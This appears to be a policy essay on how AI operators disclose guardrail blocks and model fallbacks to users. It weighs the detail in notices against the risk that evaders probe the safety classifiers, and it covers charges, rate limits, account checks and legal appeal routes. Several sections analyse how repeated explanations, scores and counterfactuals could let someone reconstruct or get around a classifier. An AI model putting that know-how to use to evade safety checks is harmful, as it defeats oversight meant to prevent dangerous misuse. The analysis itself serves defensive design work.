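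OpenAI did not present this silence as part of the safeguard, and it did less damage than Anthropic's plan would have. GPT-5.2 gave its normal answer, not a deliberately weakened one, and a developer with access to the logs could later find the affected answers. But a user with neither the logs nor the test version was in much the same position as a user of Fable 5 on its first day. An operator can avoid this by having the notice ready before it switches the guardrail on. If an emergency forces it to act first, it can keep a record and contact the affected users afterwards.

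OpenAI has since given users more control over the switch. Its help page on additional safety checks describes a button that lets users retry a held-up request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. The company promises that its coding tool Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but that promise applies only to this button and not to every guardrail OpenAI runs.

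An operator may sometimes need to keep an investigation secret while it looks into what seems to be an organised attack. It can still tell users when a safety check has blocked their requests, because that message doesn't reveal to an attacker who is watching or what they have found.

### How much to say

An operator that tells the user the guardrail acted can choose from five levels of detail. The table shows how much detail Anthropic and OpenAI give in 2026.

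| Level of detail | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | A notice in the apps and a "refusal" marker for developers | A message about an additional check, or "This content can't be shown" |
| Which model answered | Yes, in the apps and in API responses | Yes, in API logs and later in notices for the GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting; with the retry button, the user chooses the model |
| Category of harm | Usually, for developers; blank if no named category fits | In older messages and in an error code for developers, but not in the newer messages |
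| Which part of the input triggered the guardrail | No | No |
| What change would alter the result | General advice on requests for the model's reasoning | General advice on cybersecurity and biology |

Anyone who relies on the quality of an answer benefits from knowing which model wrote it. For example, a scientist who uses an answer in a publication needs to know that it came from Opus 5 and not Fable 5.1. The name gives almost no help to someone trying to evade the guardrail, who would soon notice the weaker answers anyway, so operators have no good reason to leave it out.

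The category gives the user a first idea of why the request was refused. In Anthropic's sample response, the category is "cyber" and the explanation reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The explanation is easier to read than the label but adds no information. If the refusal fits no named category, Anthropic leaves both fields empty, and it warns developers that this is normal and permanent. A deployer that receives empty fields should tell the user that Anthropic gave no category, because a guess could lead the user to change the wrong thing.

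OpenAI's newer messages contain less information than its older ones. Some app versions displayed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which names the risk area but sounds like an accusation. The newer "This content can't be shown" doesn't sound accusatory, but it also doesn't name the area. Either the current request or the account's recent activity can cause the problem, and neither message makes clear which one did. Users can change the request, but they can do little about recent activity except wait.

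Neither company identifies the part of the input that set off the guardrail, although doing so could save an honest user a lot of time. Because Anthropic's classifiers read everything the model reads, the cause may be text that the user has never seen. An operator could name the source, such as an attached file or a search result, without quoting the text. This would help a user who hasn't seen the text far more than it would help an evader who wrote it.

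Highlighting the exact words is riskier, and the highlight may be wrong. A score can depend on several passages together, so removing the highest-scoring passage may not change the result. To check, the operator would have to remove that passage and run the classifier again. An evader who received the outcome of this test would know exactly what to disguise.

Advice on what to change can name the phrase to delete, but it is safer to describe in general terms the work that the operator permits. Anthropic gives the fullest advice, in its guidance on requests for the model's internal reasoning. It lists typical causes, such as a "reasoning" field that a developer has asked the model to fill in, and tells developers to check their system prompts and tool descriptions. It also suggests alternatives, including a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind a result.

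Anthropic can publish this advice without revealing much, because a developer who follows it no longer gets the full reasoning. In biology, permitted and forbidden requests may differ by only a few laboratory details, so equally specific advice would be harder to write safely. The five levels are therefore not in strict order of risk. General advice on what to change can reveal less than the exact words that triggered the guardrail.

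### When a deployer stands in between

Many people use Claude through another company's product, and that company controls what they see. Suppose a business sells a study assistant built on Fable 5.1, and a student's question triggers the biology guardrail. By default, Anthropic returns a response that contains no text but includes a refusal marker, the category "bio" and a short explanation. The business can display the explanation or write its own message. If its developers didn't plan for refusals, the student may see a blank answer.

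The deployer can also ask Anthropic to retry refused requests automatically on a recommended model. The response then contains the new answer, the name of the model that wrote it, and a "fallback" block that records which model declined, which one took over and the category. If the deployer's software prints only the answer's text, the student gets a weaker model's answer without a notice, even though Anthropic sent one and nobody at the deployer meant to hide it.

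A deployer can easily fail to tell the user about a switch between models by accident, for two reasons. If the guardrail acts while an answer is appearing word by word, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen, so the student reads what looks like one answer although two models wrote it. After a fallback, Anthropic also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses contain no fallback block, because no model declined the requests. A deployer that looks only for the block would show one notice and leave the following answers unmarked, so it needs to check the model name on every response.

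Notices are even easier to lose when the product is an agent, a program in which a model works through many steps and may hand some to other models. According to Anthropic's guide, a single turn can produce several refusals, and a fallback setting on the main request does not apply to model calls made inside tools. The customer may see only the finished report, so a deployer could add a list of the steps that a guardrail stopped or a different model completed.

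Some deployers will want to drop the notice. They may not want customers to read that a request "could enable cyber harm", or to find out whose model they are using. Anthropic asks developers to display the explanation, but the response format doesn't ensure that they do. An operator could require deployers to show a minimal notice as a condition of access. Deployers could meet this requirement with one sentence explaining that a safety check moved the request to a less capable model, without naming their supplier.

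### What the user studies measured

The research suggests that an operator would reward concealment if it chose its wording by asking users which refusals they like best. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four simulated chatbots and rated eight answers that the researchers had written in advance, giving 3,840 ratings of request-answer pairs. The requests sounded neutral, such as one for classic jokes, but the researchers gave each participant a harmless motive for half of them and a harmful motive for the rest.

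The answers came in five styles: a full answer and four kinds of refusal. These were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information, and "partial compliance", which gave general information without usable details. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and openness about the decision. All four kinds of refusal scored worse than a full answer, but partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The participant's assigned motive made almost no difference, and whether the answer matched their expectations mattered most.

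Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague response that never states that the model is refusing, and they describe its effect as "an illusion of compliance". The most popular way to refuse was therefore covert, yet participants rated it as more transparent than a flat refusal. They may not have noticed the refusal, in which case they could hardly object to it. Half the ratings also came from participants pretending to have a harmful purpose, and an operator has little reason to please users who really have one.

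Of the response styles in the study, the open refusal that offered related information was the most similar to partial compliance that admits leaving something out. It scored between partial compliance and a flat refusal. That suggests users would be somewhat less satisfied if an operator admitted holding something back, but the study can't show how much less, because the two styles also gave different amounts of information. An operator could test this directly by giving all users the same partial answer and adding a sentence about the omission for half of them.

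In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals. They showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers, some true and some false. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. Half of those who saw refusals got only "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly the same words. The other half also got a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

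When the system refused twice, giving the reason raised participants' average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing did not make the system look more careful, because participants did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

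These refusals were for lack of knowledge, not safety, and people may react differently when a company suspects danger. The reasons also gave participants nothing they could act on. But if the pattern holds for guardrails, a short explanation will be least helpful to the people who are blocked most often, such as a biologist whose daily work falls inside the safety margin. They would need a better way to get answers more than a reworded explanation.

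The wording of a refusal can also misplace blame. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 responses by the reason given for refusing. A model could say that it lacked the ability, that its rules forbade the request, or that the request was wrong. Most of the models mainly gave moral reasons, which place the responsibility on the person asking. In 2% of cases, a separate safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error, which the paper treats as about the barest refusal possible.

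Li and colleagues used only harmful requests and asked no users for their reactions, so their results don't show how often models scold harmless people. The distinction still matters for guardrail notices, because calling a request inside the safety margin unethical would contradict the operator's own view that it is probably harmless. A reason based on the company's rules would be accurate and insult no one.

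Neither user study tested whether people understood what had happened. A satisfied user may still believe that the stronger model wrote the answer, or that the whole topic is forbidden when only one detail was. An operator could test understanding by showing people a notice and then asking which model answered, whether their account is at risk and what they can do next. It could also check whether they go on to finish a permitted task. Professional testers could then try to get past the guardrail using the same notices, to show how much the added clarity helps people evade it.

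### One notice at three lengths

The pharmacology student from the first section, who attached lecture notes and asked how a toxin in snake venom lowers blood pressure, could receive a short notice:

> A safety check stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from answering. Claude Opus 5 wrote this answer instead.

This is true and gives an evader almost no useful information. It also warns the student that the answer may be weaker. But she will probably assume her question caused the problem and spend time rewording it, when the cause was a paragraph in the notes. She may also wonder whether she has broken a rule. An operator that knows nothing more about the cause could reasonably tell her only this much, as long as it links to a page that answers the question about rule-breaking.

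A medium notice could deal with both problems:

> An automated biology check stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from answering, so Claude Opus 5 wrote this answer. The check reacted to your attached file, not to your question. It sometimes stops harmless work, and this notice does not mean you broke a rule. General questions about how toxins affect the body are allowed. You can ask again without the file or report a mistake.

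The notice gives the student something useful to try without accusing her. An evader learns that the file caused the block, but could have found that out by sending the file and the question separately. But the operator must be able to support each statement. It should rerun the classifier without the file before saying that the file caused the block, and it should check that its guardrail usually lets general questions through before promising that they are allowed.

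A long notice would add the exact cause:

> The paragraph on page 4 about purifying the venom triggered the check. If you delete the two sentences that give concentrations, Claude Fable 5.1 will answer.

The student gains little from this, because she wanted to know about blood pressure and could already ask without the file. An evader learns that concentrations raise the score and can leave them out of other requests. The promise in the last sentence may also be false by the next day if the operator retrains the classifier. These details suit a reviewer checking the decision better, or perhaps a researcher whose identity and work the operator has verified.

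The medium notice is the best default for ordinary users. If the operator can't tell which input triggered the check, it can leave the references to the file out of the notice.

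## Limiting what repeated explanations give away

A single notice reveals little to an evader, but someone who collects hundreds may work out part of the detection logic. Information theory sets an upper limit on how quickly this can happen. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A response with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits on average, reaching that maximum only when all N values are equally likely.

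| What the user sees | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Answered or blocked | 2 | 1 bit |
| Answered, one of Anthropic's five categories, or a refusal with no category | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Which of ten files or search results set off the guardrail | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A risk score from 0.00 to 1.00 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Which of 500 sentences set off the guardrail | 500 | 9.0 bits |

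Multiplying the last column by the number of requests gives an upper limit on the total leak. Suppose a very simple classifier has 1,000 weights and stores each in 16 bits, for a total of 16,000 bits. Recovering an arbitrary set of weights exactly would take at least 16,000 yes-or-no answers, but about 2,400 visible scores might be enough.

### Ordinary requests and chosen ones

Most responses carry far less than the maximum. In the live trial that Cunningham and colleagues described, the guardrail flagged 0.05% of traffic. For a typical request, the outcome then carries:

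−0.0005 × log₂ 0.0005 − 0.9995 × log₂ 0.9995 ≈ 0.006 bits

The figure is tiny because almost everyone can predict that the system will answer. When a request has an even chance of being blocked, the decision reveals one bit, as much as about 160 ordinary requests. An operator that looked only at the average would therefore greatly underestimate what a person can learn by choosing requests near the blocking threshold.

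How much a set of answers reveals about a secret rule depends on which cases they cover. If a bank's secret income threshold lies between $0 and $128,000, seven yes-or-no answers about well-chosen incomes narrow it to a $1,000 range, but seven answers about millionaires reveal almost nothing because millionaires would clear any threshold in that range.

Naming the category of a blocked request usually reveals little more than the block itself. Anthropic's seven outcomes could carry 2.8 bits of information only if the company refused six out of every seven requests, split evenly among six reasons. Someone who asks for malware can predict that any refusal will be labeled "cyber", so they learn almost nothing new from the label. A person whose harmless request unexpectedly set off the guardrail learns more from it.

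The pattern of use therefore matters more than any single notice, but an honest specialist can have much the same pattern as an evader. If a guardrail blocks 30% of a virologist's requests, each outcome gives her about 0.88 bits of information, nearly as much as an evader gets from a perfectly chosen request. An operator that restricted accounts after they had received a set number of bits would restrict the virologist too.

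### Explanations of ordinary classifiers

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of leak in classifiers that take images or a fixed list of numbers, such as an applicant's age and income. One common explanation for these classifiers is the gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each input number rose slightly. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out how quickly gradients reveal a model. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of its d features by a weight and adds up the results:

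f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The gradient of this function is its list of weights, so one explanation that shows the gradient reveals the whole model. Recovering the weights from the output alone takes about d answers, or more if the answers are only "approved" or "rejected".

Milli and colleagues also proved that gradients can be used to reconstruct a small neural network with one layer of h units between its d inputs and its output. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient stays the same until a unit switches. The difference between the gradients before and after the switch gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. Recovering an equivalent network takes on the order of h log h queries if each returns a gradient, but at least on the order of d × h if each returns only an output. With 100 units and 784 inputs, enough for a small image, that means several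 hundred queries instead of about 78,000, leaving constants aside. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact, that the questioner can submit any input, and that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'.

Gradients reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model, but by a smaller factor for larger models. *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), reports that copying the smallest network in Milli's experiments took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 with labels, but gradients reduced the queries for two larger image networks only about tenfold. In another study from the survey, copying an image classifier took 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without.

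A counterfactual explanation tells the user what change would have altered the result, such as "we would have approved this loan if your income were $3,000 higher". It reveals a point close to the classifier's decision boundary, which someone who received only yes-or-no answers would have to search for. One team in the survey used counterfactuals to copy a classifier trained on census data. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original in about 93% of cases, even though the team assumed that the copier knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Offering several different counterfactuals, which helps an applicant find a change they can make, also made copying easier. Later researchers recovered some decision trees and linear classifiers exactly, assuming that each counterfactual was the best possible one.

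Many of these studies changed the attack and the explanation together, so their results don't show how much the explanation contributed. Oksuz and colleagues recommend a direct comparison:

extra leak = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

An operator could have its testers run attacks with two versions of a notice. The attacker's knowledge and number of queries must stay the same in both tests. If the more detailed version hardly improves the attacks' success, the operator has little reason to withhold the detail.

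Explanations can also reveal information about users. For some linear models, anyone who obtains a detailed explanation of another person's result can use it to calculate that other person's private data. A guardrail notice that quotes the flagged passage would reveal private text directly, for instance to an employee who reads a deployer's logs. Naming the file that contains the passage, instead of quoting it, avoids this if the file's name isn't sensitive.

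### Why guardrails over text differ

A counterfactual for one request reveals much less about the rest of the guardrail's decision boundary than it would for a loan formula with ten inputs, because a request has no short, fixed list of features. Replacing any one word of a 500-word request with any of 10,000 others gives about five million possible changes, many of which alter what the user is asking for. The sender may also not know everything the guardrail read, and a notice written as a sentence contains far less information than a gradient with thousands of numbers.

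These differences make a full copy of the classifier harder to build, but an attacker needs only an answer to one harmful request, and may find a weakness that reveals almost nothing about the rest of the classifier. How often a copy agrees with the original is also a poor measure of danger. If a guardrail flags 0.05% of exchanges, a copy that never flagged anything would agree with it 99.95% of the time.

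Oksuz and colleagues found little research on attacks that use explanations of text classifiers or language models. The bounds for ordinary classifiers show that some explanations can leak a great deal, but an operator therefore can't use them to work out how many notices are safe. Turning explanations off wouldn't remove the risk, because people can build their own explanations from the decisions alone.

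### Coarse categories and unstable wording

People have used the visible decisions of commercial filters to approximate or evade them, so operators have reason to slow such attempts. The least intrusive way is to keep explanations coarse. Anthropic's "bio" category covers dangerous laboratory methods, but useful life-science work can also trigger it. Splitting it into eight narrower classes would add up to 3 bits of information to each biology refusal. An attacker who already knew that the subject was biology might then learn which part of the request mattered. Keeping the category broad also withholds this information from honest users, and the loss is greatest for those who are refused often, such as a virologist who sees "bio" fifty times a month.

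The wording of Anthropic's explanations can change. If the company intends this as a defence, it is a weak one, because the category label beside the text stays the same and software can read that instead. Random changes in wording give an evader no information, but they can confuse everyone else. A user complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, that the reasons for refusals changed between attempts and made debugging impossible. The complaint is unverified, and the model may have written those reasons. An operator that wants to improve its phrasing can still attach a fixed code to each meaning, so people who receive many notices can tell whether two have the same cause.

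### Charges and rate limits

Anthropic also charges for some refusals. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, it stopped charging on June 2, 2026 for requests that it refused before producing any output. On September 24 it resumed charging for such requests in three categories: biology, development of competing AI models, and extraction of the model's reasoning. It says it did this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Cybersecurity refusals are still free unless the model has already begun to answer.

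The charge for a refused request depends on its length, so it doesn't fall mainly on people trying to evade the guardrails. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The 412-token refused request in Anthropic's developer guide would cost about 0.4 cents, or $4.12 for a thousand like it. A biologist who attaches 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay $2 for each refusal, before any discount for text the system has already stored. If she has turned on automatic fallback, she also pays for the weaker model's answer.

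Anthropic limits the charge to categories with low volumes of false positives. These categories also have its lowest false-positive rates, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, an Anthropic article for app users. But the charge applies to every early refusal in them, so a vaccine researcher whose request falls inside the safety margin also pays, and Anthropic may not count her as a false positive in its figures. An operator could waive the charge for the first few dozen refusals each month, which would spare most honest users and still make mass probing expensive. It could also refund the charge when a review finds a mistake.

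Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time, work in a similar way. Anthropic counts refused requests towards its limits even when it doesn't charge for them. A limit is more effective when each response reveals little. For example, 50 requests a day can reveal at most 50 bits if the customer sees only yes-or-no outcomes, but over 330 if scores are visible. Oksuz and colleagues point out that people can spread queries over several identities, and that an efficient attack may need so few queries that it looks like normal use. A generous limit on all traffic barely affects someone whose work is close to what the rules prohibit. A limit on refusals alone would affect her more than almost anyone else, and if her laboratory shared one account, it could block her colleagues too.

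### Judging the account

An operator can also consider who is asking. Anthropic says it is working on ways to block fewer legitimate requests, including using "a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't list. Such signals could change the estimated probability that a request is harmful. In the first section's invented example, the operator blocks any request with a probability above 0.001. It might estimate 0.002 for a request from a new account and block it, but estimate 0.0005 for the same request from an account with years of ordinary use and answer it. This also makes probing less reliable, because what someone learns on one account may not hold on another.

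Whether this helps a virologist depends on which signals are used. A confirmed employer or a long payment history would probably count in her favour. A signal that favours users with few past flags would count against her, since her normal work produces flags, and each one would make the next more likely. Students and independent researchers may have neither an institution nor a long history. Verified-access programmes can help some of these people, but others won't qualify.

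Activity across an account can reveal things that no single request does. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described accounts that Anthropic had closed. The users had hidden their locations and disguised the purpose of their work. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate research. Anthropic couldn't establish whether the users meant harm, and it acted on the combination of sensitive work and concealment. Acting on concealment protects legitimate scientists in sensitive fields better than acting on the subject alone, because they seldom need to disguise what they study. But some people hide their location for privacy, so a hidden location alone would be weak evidence.

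When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, it responded to repeated flags by checking the whole account more closely, although it had earlier planned to check single requests in most cases. If an account had recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI judged potentially risky, extra checks could run on every request to two of the GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The extra checks had no fixed duration, and new risky activity could extend them. Reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button didn't end them immediately.

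Delay is milder than refusal, but for some people it may almost never end. Suppose the checks stop after seven days without a flag, and a security researcher's normal work produces two flags a week on average, at random times. She then has only about a 14% chance of getting through any given seven days without a flag. Even her requests for help with a spreadsheet would take longer, because of security work that might be entirely legitimate. An operator could reduce these delays by checking only requests in the area that raised the flags, and by setting a date after which the checks stop unless a person renews them.

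A shorter version of OpenAI's help article from late July leaves out the account-level checks and what triggers them, so users who read it can't tell whether such checks still apply to them. Disclosing that the checks exist tells evaders little, because they would notice the delays anyway, and it spares honest users from rewording harmless requests that didn't cause the delays.

A company that judges accounts also has to decide whose account to judge. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a deployer identify the end customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer without cutting off the rest. The deployer can then see whether Anthropic has restricted or banned a customer. OpenAI's identifiers for end users serve the same purpose, but OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock" an identifier it has blocked for what it considers a high-confidence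 violation. A block that cannot be reversed is hard to justify for people whose legitimate work regularly resembles misuse.

### Delay and retraining

An evader who is learning from explanations needs each one before choosing the next request. An operator could send the short notice immediately and the detailed reason a day later. Someone who needed seven rounds of detailed answers would then wait a week instead of a few minutes. The delay is less effective against someone who sends many different requests at once.

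The delay would probably bother a virologist less than the student who asks one question and never returns. The virologist will send similar requests next week and can still use the explanation. To provide it, the operator has to keep a record of the request. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5.1 to accept 30 days of data retention, so it could explain a refusal later. By contrast, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* warns that the company can't give details in some cases, such as when a customer has chosen zero data retention. (That article concerns a system that watches what AI agents do, not the biology and cybersecurity checks on requests.)

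Frequent retraining can make what evaders have learned outdated, but it does the same to what honest users know. Small changes to the line mostly affect requests close to it, so specialists notice them more than other users do. Retraining can hurt specialists, as Anthropic's June update did in coding, or help them, as its August update did in biology. Retraining also makes outside testing harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that any score measured with the classifiers on describes a system that keeps changing. A tester can't tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from a new classifier unless the operator publishes the dates and version numbers of its updates.

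For people whose requests come close to what the guardrail blocks, a limit on detailed explanations would do less harm than most limits on access. An operator could give each account, say, 20 detailed explanations a month and then send only the short notice, without charging more or slowing other requests. Nahar and colleagues found that giving reasons raised satisfaction much less when refusals were frequent, so a virologist might not miss the later explanations much. She would still know each time that the guardrail had acted and which model had answered.

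## Correcting mistakes without disclosing the rule

When an operator limits its explanations, users have less information with which to contest a block. Courts have faced this problem in credit scoring and airport security, where people also challenge automated decisions without seeing the rule. They usually respond by giving the person a plain explanation of the decision and letting someone else check it against the full record.

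### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as unable to pay. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria made the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone.

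The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything further. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment that lost her the contract had the opposite result. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had told CK enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the EU's highest court what information the company had to give her.

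In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must describe the decision the company really made, so Dun & Bradstreet had to say how the unfavourable assessment came about and why it differed from the score it had sent. A guardrail operator would fail this test if it let a language model write a plausible reason for a block without checking what had triggered the classifier.

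The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. It added that a company must still explain itself when its system is complicated.

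The judgment doesn't require operators to send users their weights and thresholds. But the court suggested that a suitable explanation in a case like CK's would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An evader could collect hundreds of these counterfactuals to work out the rule, though CK needed only one. The court offered this explanation as one possibility, so an operator could argue for a safer one, such as naming the file that triggered the guardrail and describing the work the guardrail permits.

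Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The court rejected this because the interests have to be weighed case by case. It also ruled that if a company believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person receives. The person may get only part of it, but secrecy isn't a valid reason to tell them nothing.

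This procedure protects people like CK, who could never have discovered from "equal weight" alone that the description was wrong. But it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment from Luxembourg, and a researcher whose request is blocked needs an answer within days.

### Passengers and secret criteria

Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect a commercial secret. Police and border agencies have a reason for secrecy that is closer to a guardrail operator's, since people who know the search criteria can avoid detection. The Court of Justice's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerns the EU law under which airlines pass booking data to national passenger information units. The units automatically check the data against databases and preset criteria for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A Belgian human rights association challenged the system.

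The court upheld the law on strict conditions. Staff must review every match individually, following clear and objective criteria, and the unit must document its work. The authorities may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone. If the human review and the automated result differ, the review takes priority. The court insisted on this partly because the searches had produced a fairly large number of false positives.

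While the authorities are handling a case, they do not necessarily have to show the passenger the criteria or the program that applies them. But they must make sure the passenger understands how both work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where State security is threatened.

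The judgment therefore supports secrecy less than its first half suggests. It lets an authority withhold the rule during its own procedure, but in court the person normally gets to see it. The judgment binds public authorities, and an AI company that blocks a prompt isn't one. An operator that cited it as a model would still have to accept that users would normally see the rule in court. The operator could seriously argue that the security exception covers a classifier that screens requests about pathogens, but would struggle to argue the same for the classifier that stops people from building competing AI models.

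Learned rules also make the duty harder to meet. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the passenger units may not use machine learning that changes the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. A guardrail that staff retrain and test before release doesn't change itself in this way, but its operator may be unable to describe what the classifier has learned. The operator could instead explain the written rules it used to produce the training data and report how often the classifier departs from them.

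### What the Digital Services Act covers

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and designed it mainly for services that store and publish what users post. Three of its articles set out the kind of procedure a blocked user might want.

Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user for illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must include the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground, whether they used automated means, and how the user can challenge it. They don't have to include the detection logic. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must reverse wrong decisions promptly and may not leave complaints to software alone. Article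 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement.

Whether these articles apply depends on what the guardrail did:

| Intervention | Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Complaint and outside settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | Explanation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked prompt | Doubtful | Not in a private chat | Rarely, since one block seldom has a serious effect |
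| Fallback | More doubtful, since the service still answers | Not in a private chat | Rarely |
| Closed account | Probably, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | Only if the service also publishes users' content | Possibly, if no human took the decision and the loss is serious |

A chatbot that stores users' conversations and files arguably hosts that material. But a guardrail that blocks a prompt usually leaves the prompt in place and withholds the model's answer, which the user didn't provide, so the user would have to argue that the block suspended part of the service, which Article 17 also covers. A user whose account is closed has a much easier argument because Article 17 explicitly lists account closures.

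Article 17 requires a statement of reasons when a service acts because it considers the user's information illegal or contrary to its terms. An operator that blocks a request it believes is probably harmless, to keep a safety margin, and tells the user that they have broken no rule, isn't claiming either. Users blocked this way may therefore have the weakest right to a statement of reasons, even though they have the best reason to complain.

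Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A service that offers only private chatbot conversations doesn't do that. If a company lets users publish conversations or custom chatbots, those features might qualify, and a user whose published chatbot was removed could then use both procedures.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't depend on publication, but they require a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing one prompt will rarely have such effects, but closing an account might. CK's case shows that the sums involved can be small, since her contract cost less than a premium seat at $15 a month in the discounted plan announced in Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). However, the court assumed that the rules applied to CK, so it didn't decide how serious an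 effect must be. Judging an account is also closer to what the GDPR regulates than judging a single text, because the law's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's reliability or behaviour.

EU law therefore offers most to people who lose an account and little to people whose requests are blocked or sent to a weaker model. An operator that wants a fair procedure for the second group will have to set one up voluntarily.

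### Reasons without a formula, and lawyers who see the secret

American lenders have long given reasons for rejecting applicants while keeping their scoring formulas private. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt. A lender may not just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but it doesn't have to reveal the formula or explain how each factor lowered the score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

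Giving specific reasons for a refusal works fairly well for loans because someone who then pays off a debt has become a better risk. A guardrail operator can also give a specific reason without helping evaders when the reason concerns the task itself. For example, "You asked for working attack code" is specific, whereas "our system detected a risk" is as vague as telling a loan applicant that their score was too low.

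A decision sometimes depends on evidence that nobody can safely summarise. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected in closed hearings. Once an advocate has read the material, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without the court's permission. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that people subject to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must still be told enough about the allegations to instruct their lawyers effectively.

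The arrangement lets a lawyer on the person's side test the evidence, but the lawyer can't ask the person the questions that matter most. Suppose a guardrail closes a scientist's account partly because she connected from three countries in a week. She may have been at conferences, but a lawyer who has read the file can't ask about her travel without revealing the signal. One solution is to send every appellant the same questionnaire about travel, shared logins and current projects before anyone opens the file. EU trade-secret law avoids the problem in lawsuits over stolen secrets by giving access to at least one person from each side, along with their lawyers. An operator can't give that access to an anonymous account holder who may be the attacker.

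Providing a cleared advocate for every blocked prompt would cost far too much. An operator could instead pay an outside body to keep a small panel of advocates for cases such as a closed account or a laboratory that a guardrail blocks every week.

### What AI companies offer

A blocked user in 2026 usually finds a feedback button. In its article, Anthropic asks users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to press "Send feedback" when a block seems unrelated to the subjects its classifiers cover, or when legitimate security work keeps triggering fallbacks. It uses the reports to improve the safeguards, but does not promise in the article to reply or reconsider the decision. Neither case applies to a virologist, because biology is a subject the classifiers cover and her request isn't security work. Anthropic directs organisations like hers to a verification programme.

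OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button for reporting mistakes. If mistakes recur, users can contact support with a request ID, which lets staff find the decision. Both companies accept appeals against account closures through online forms. These forms don't help much if the user knows only a label such as "Cyber Abuse", because they can't tell which conversations to explain.

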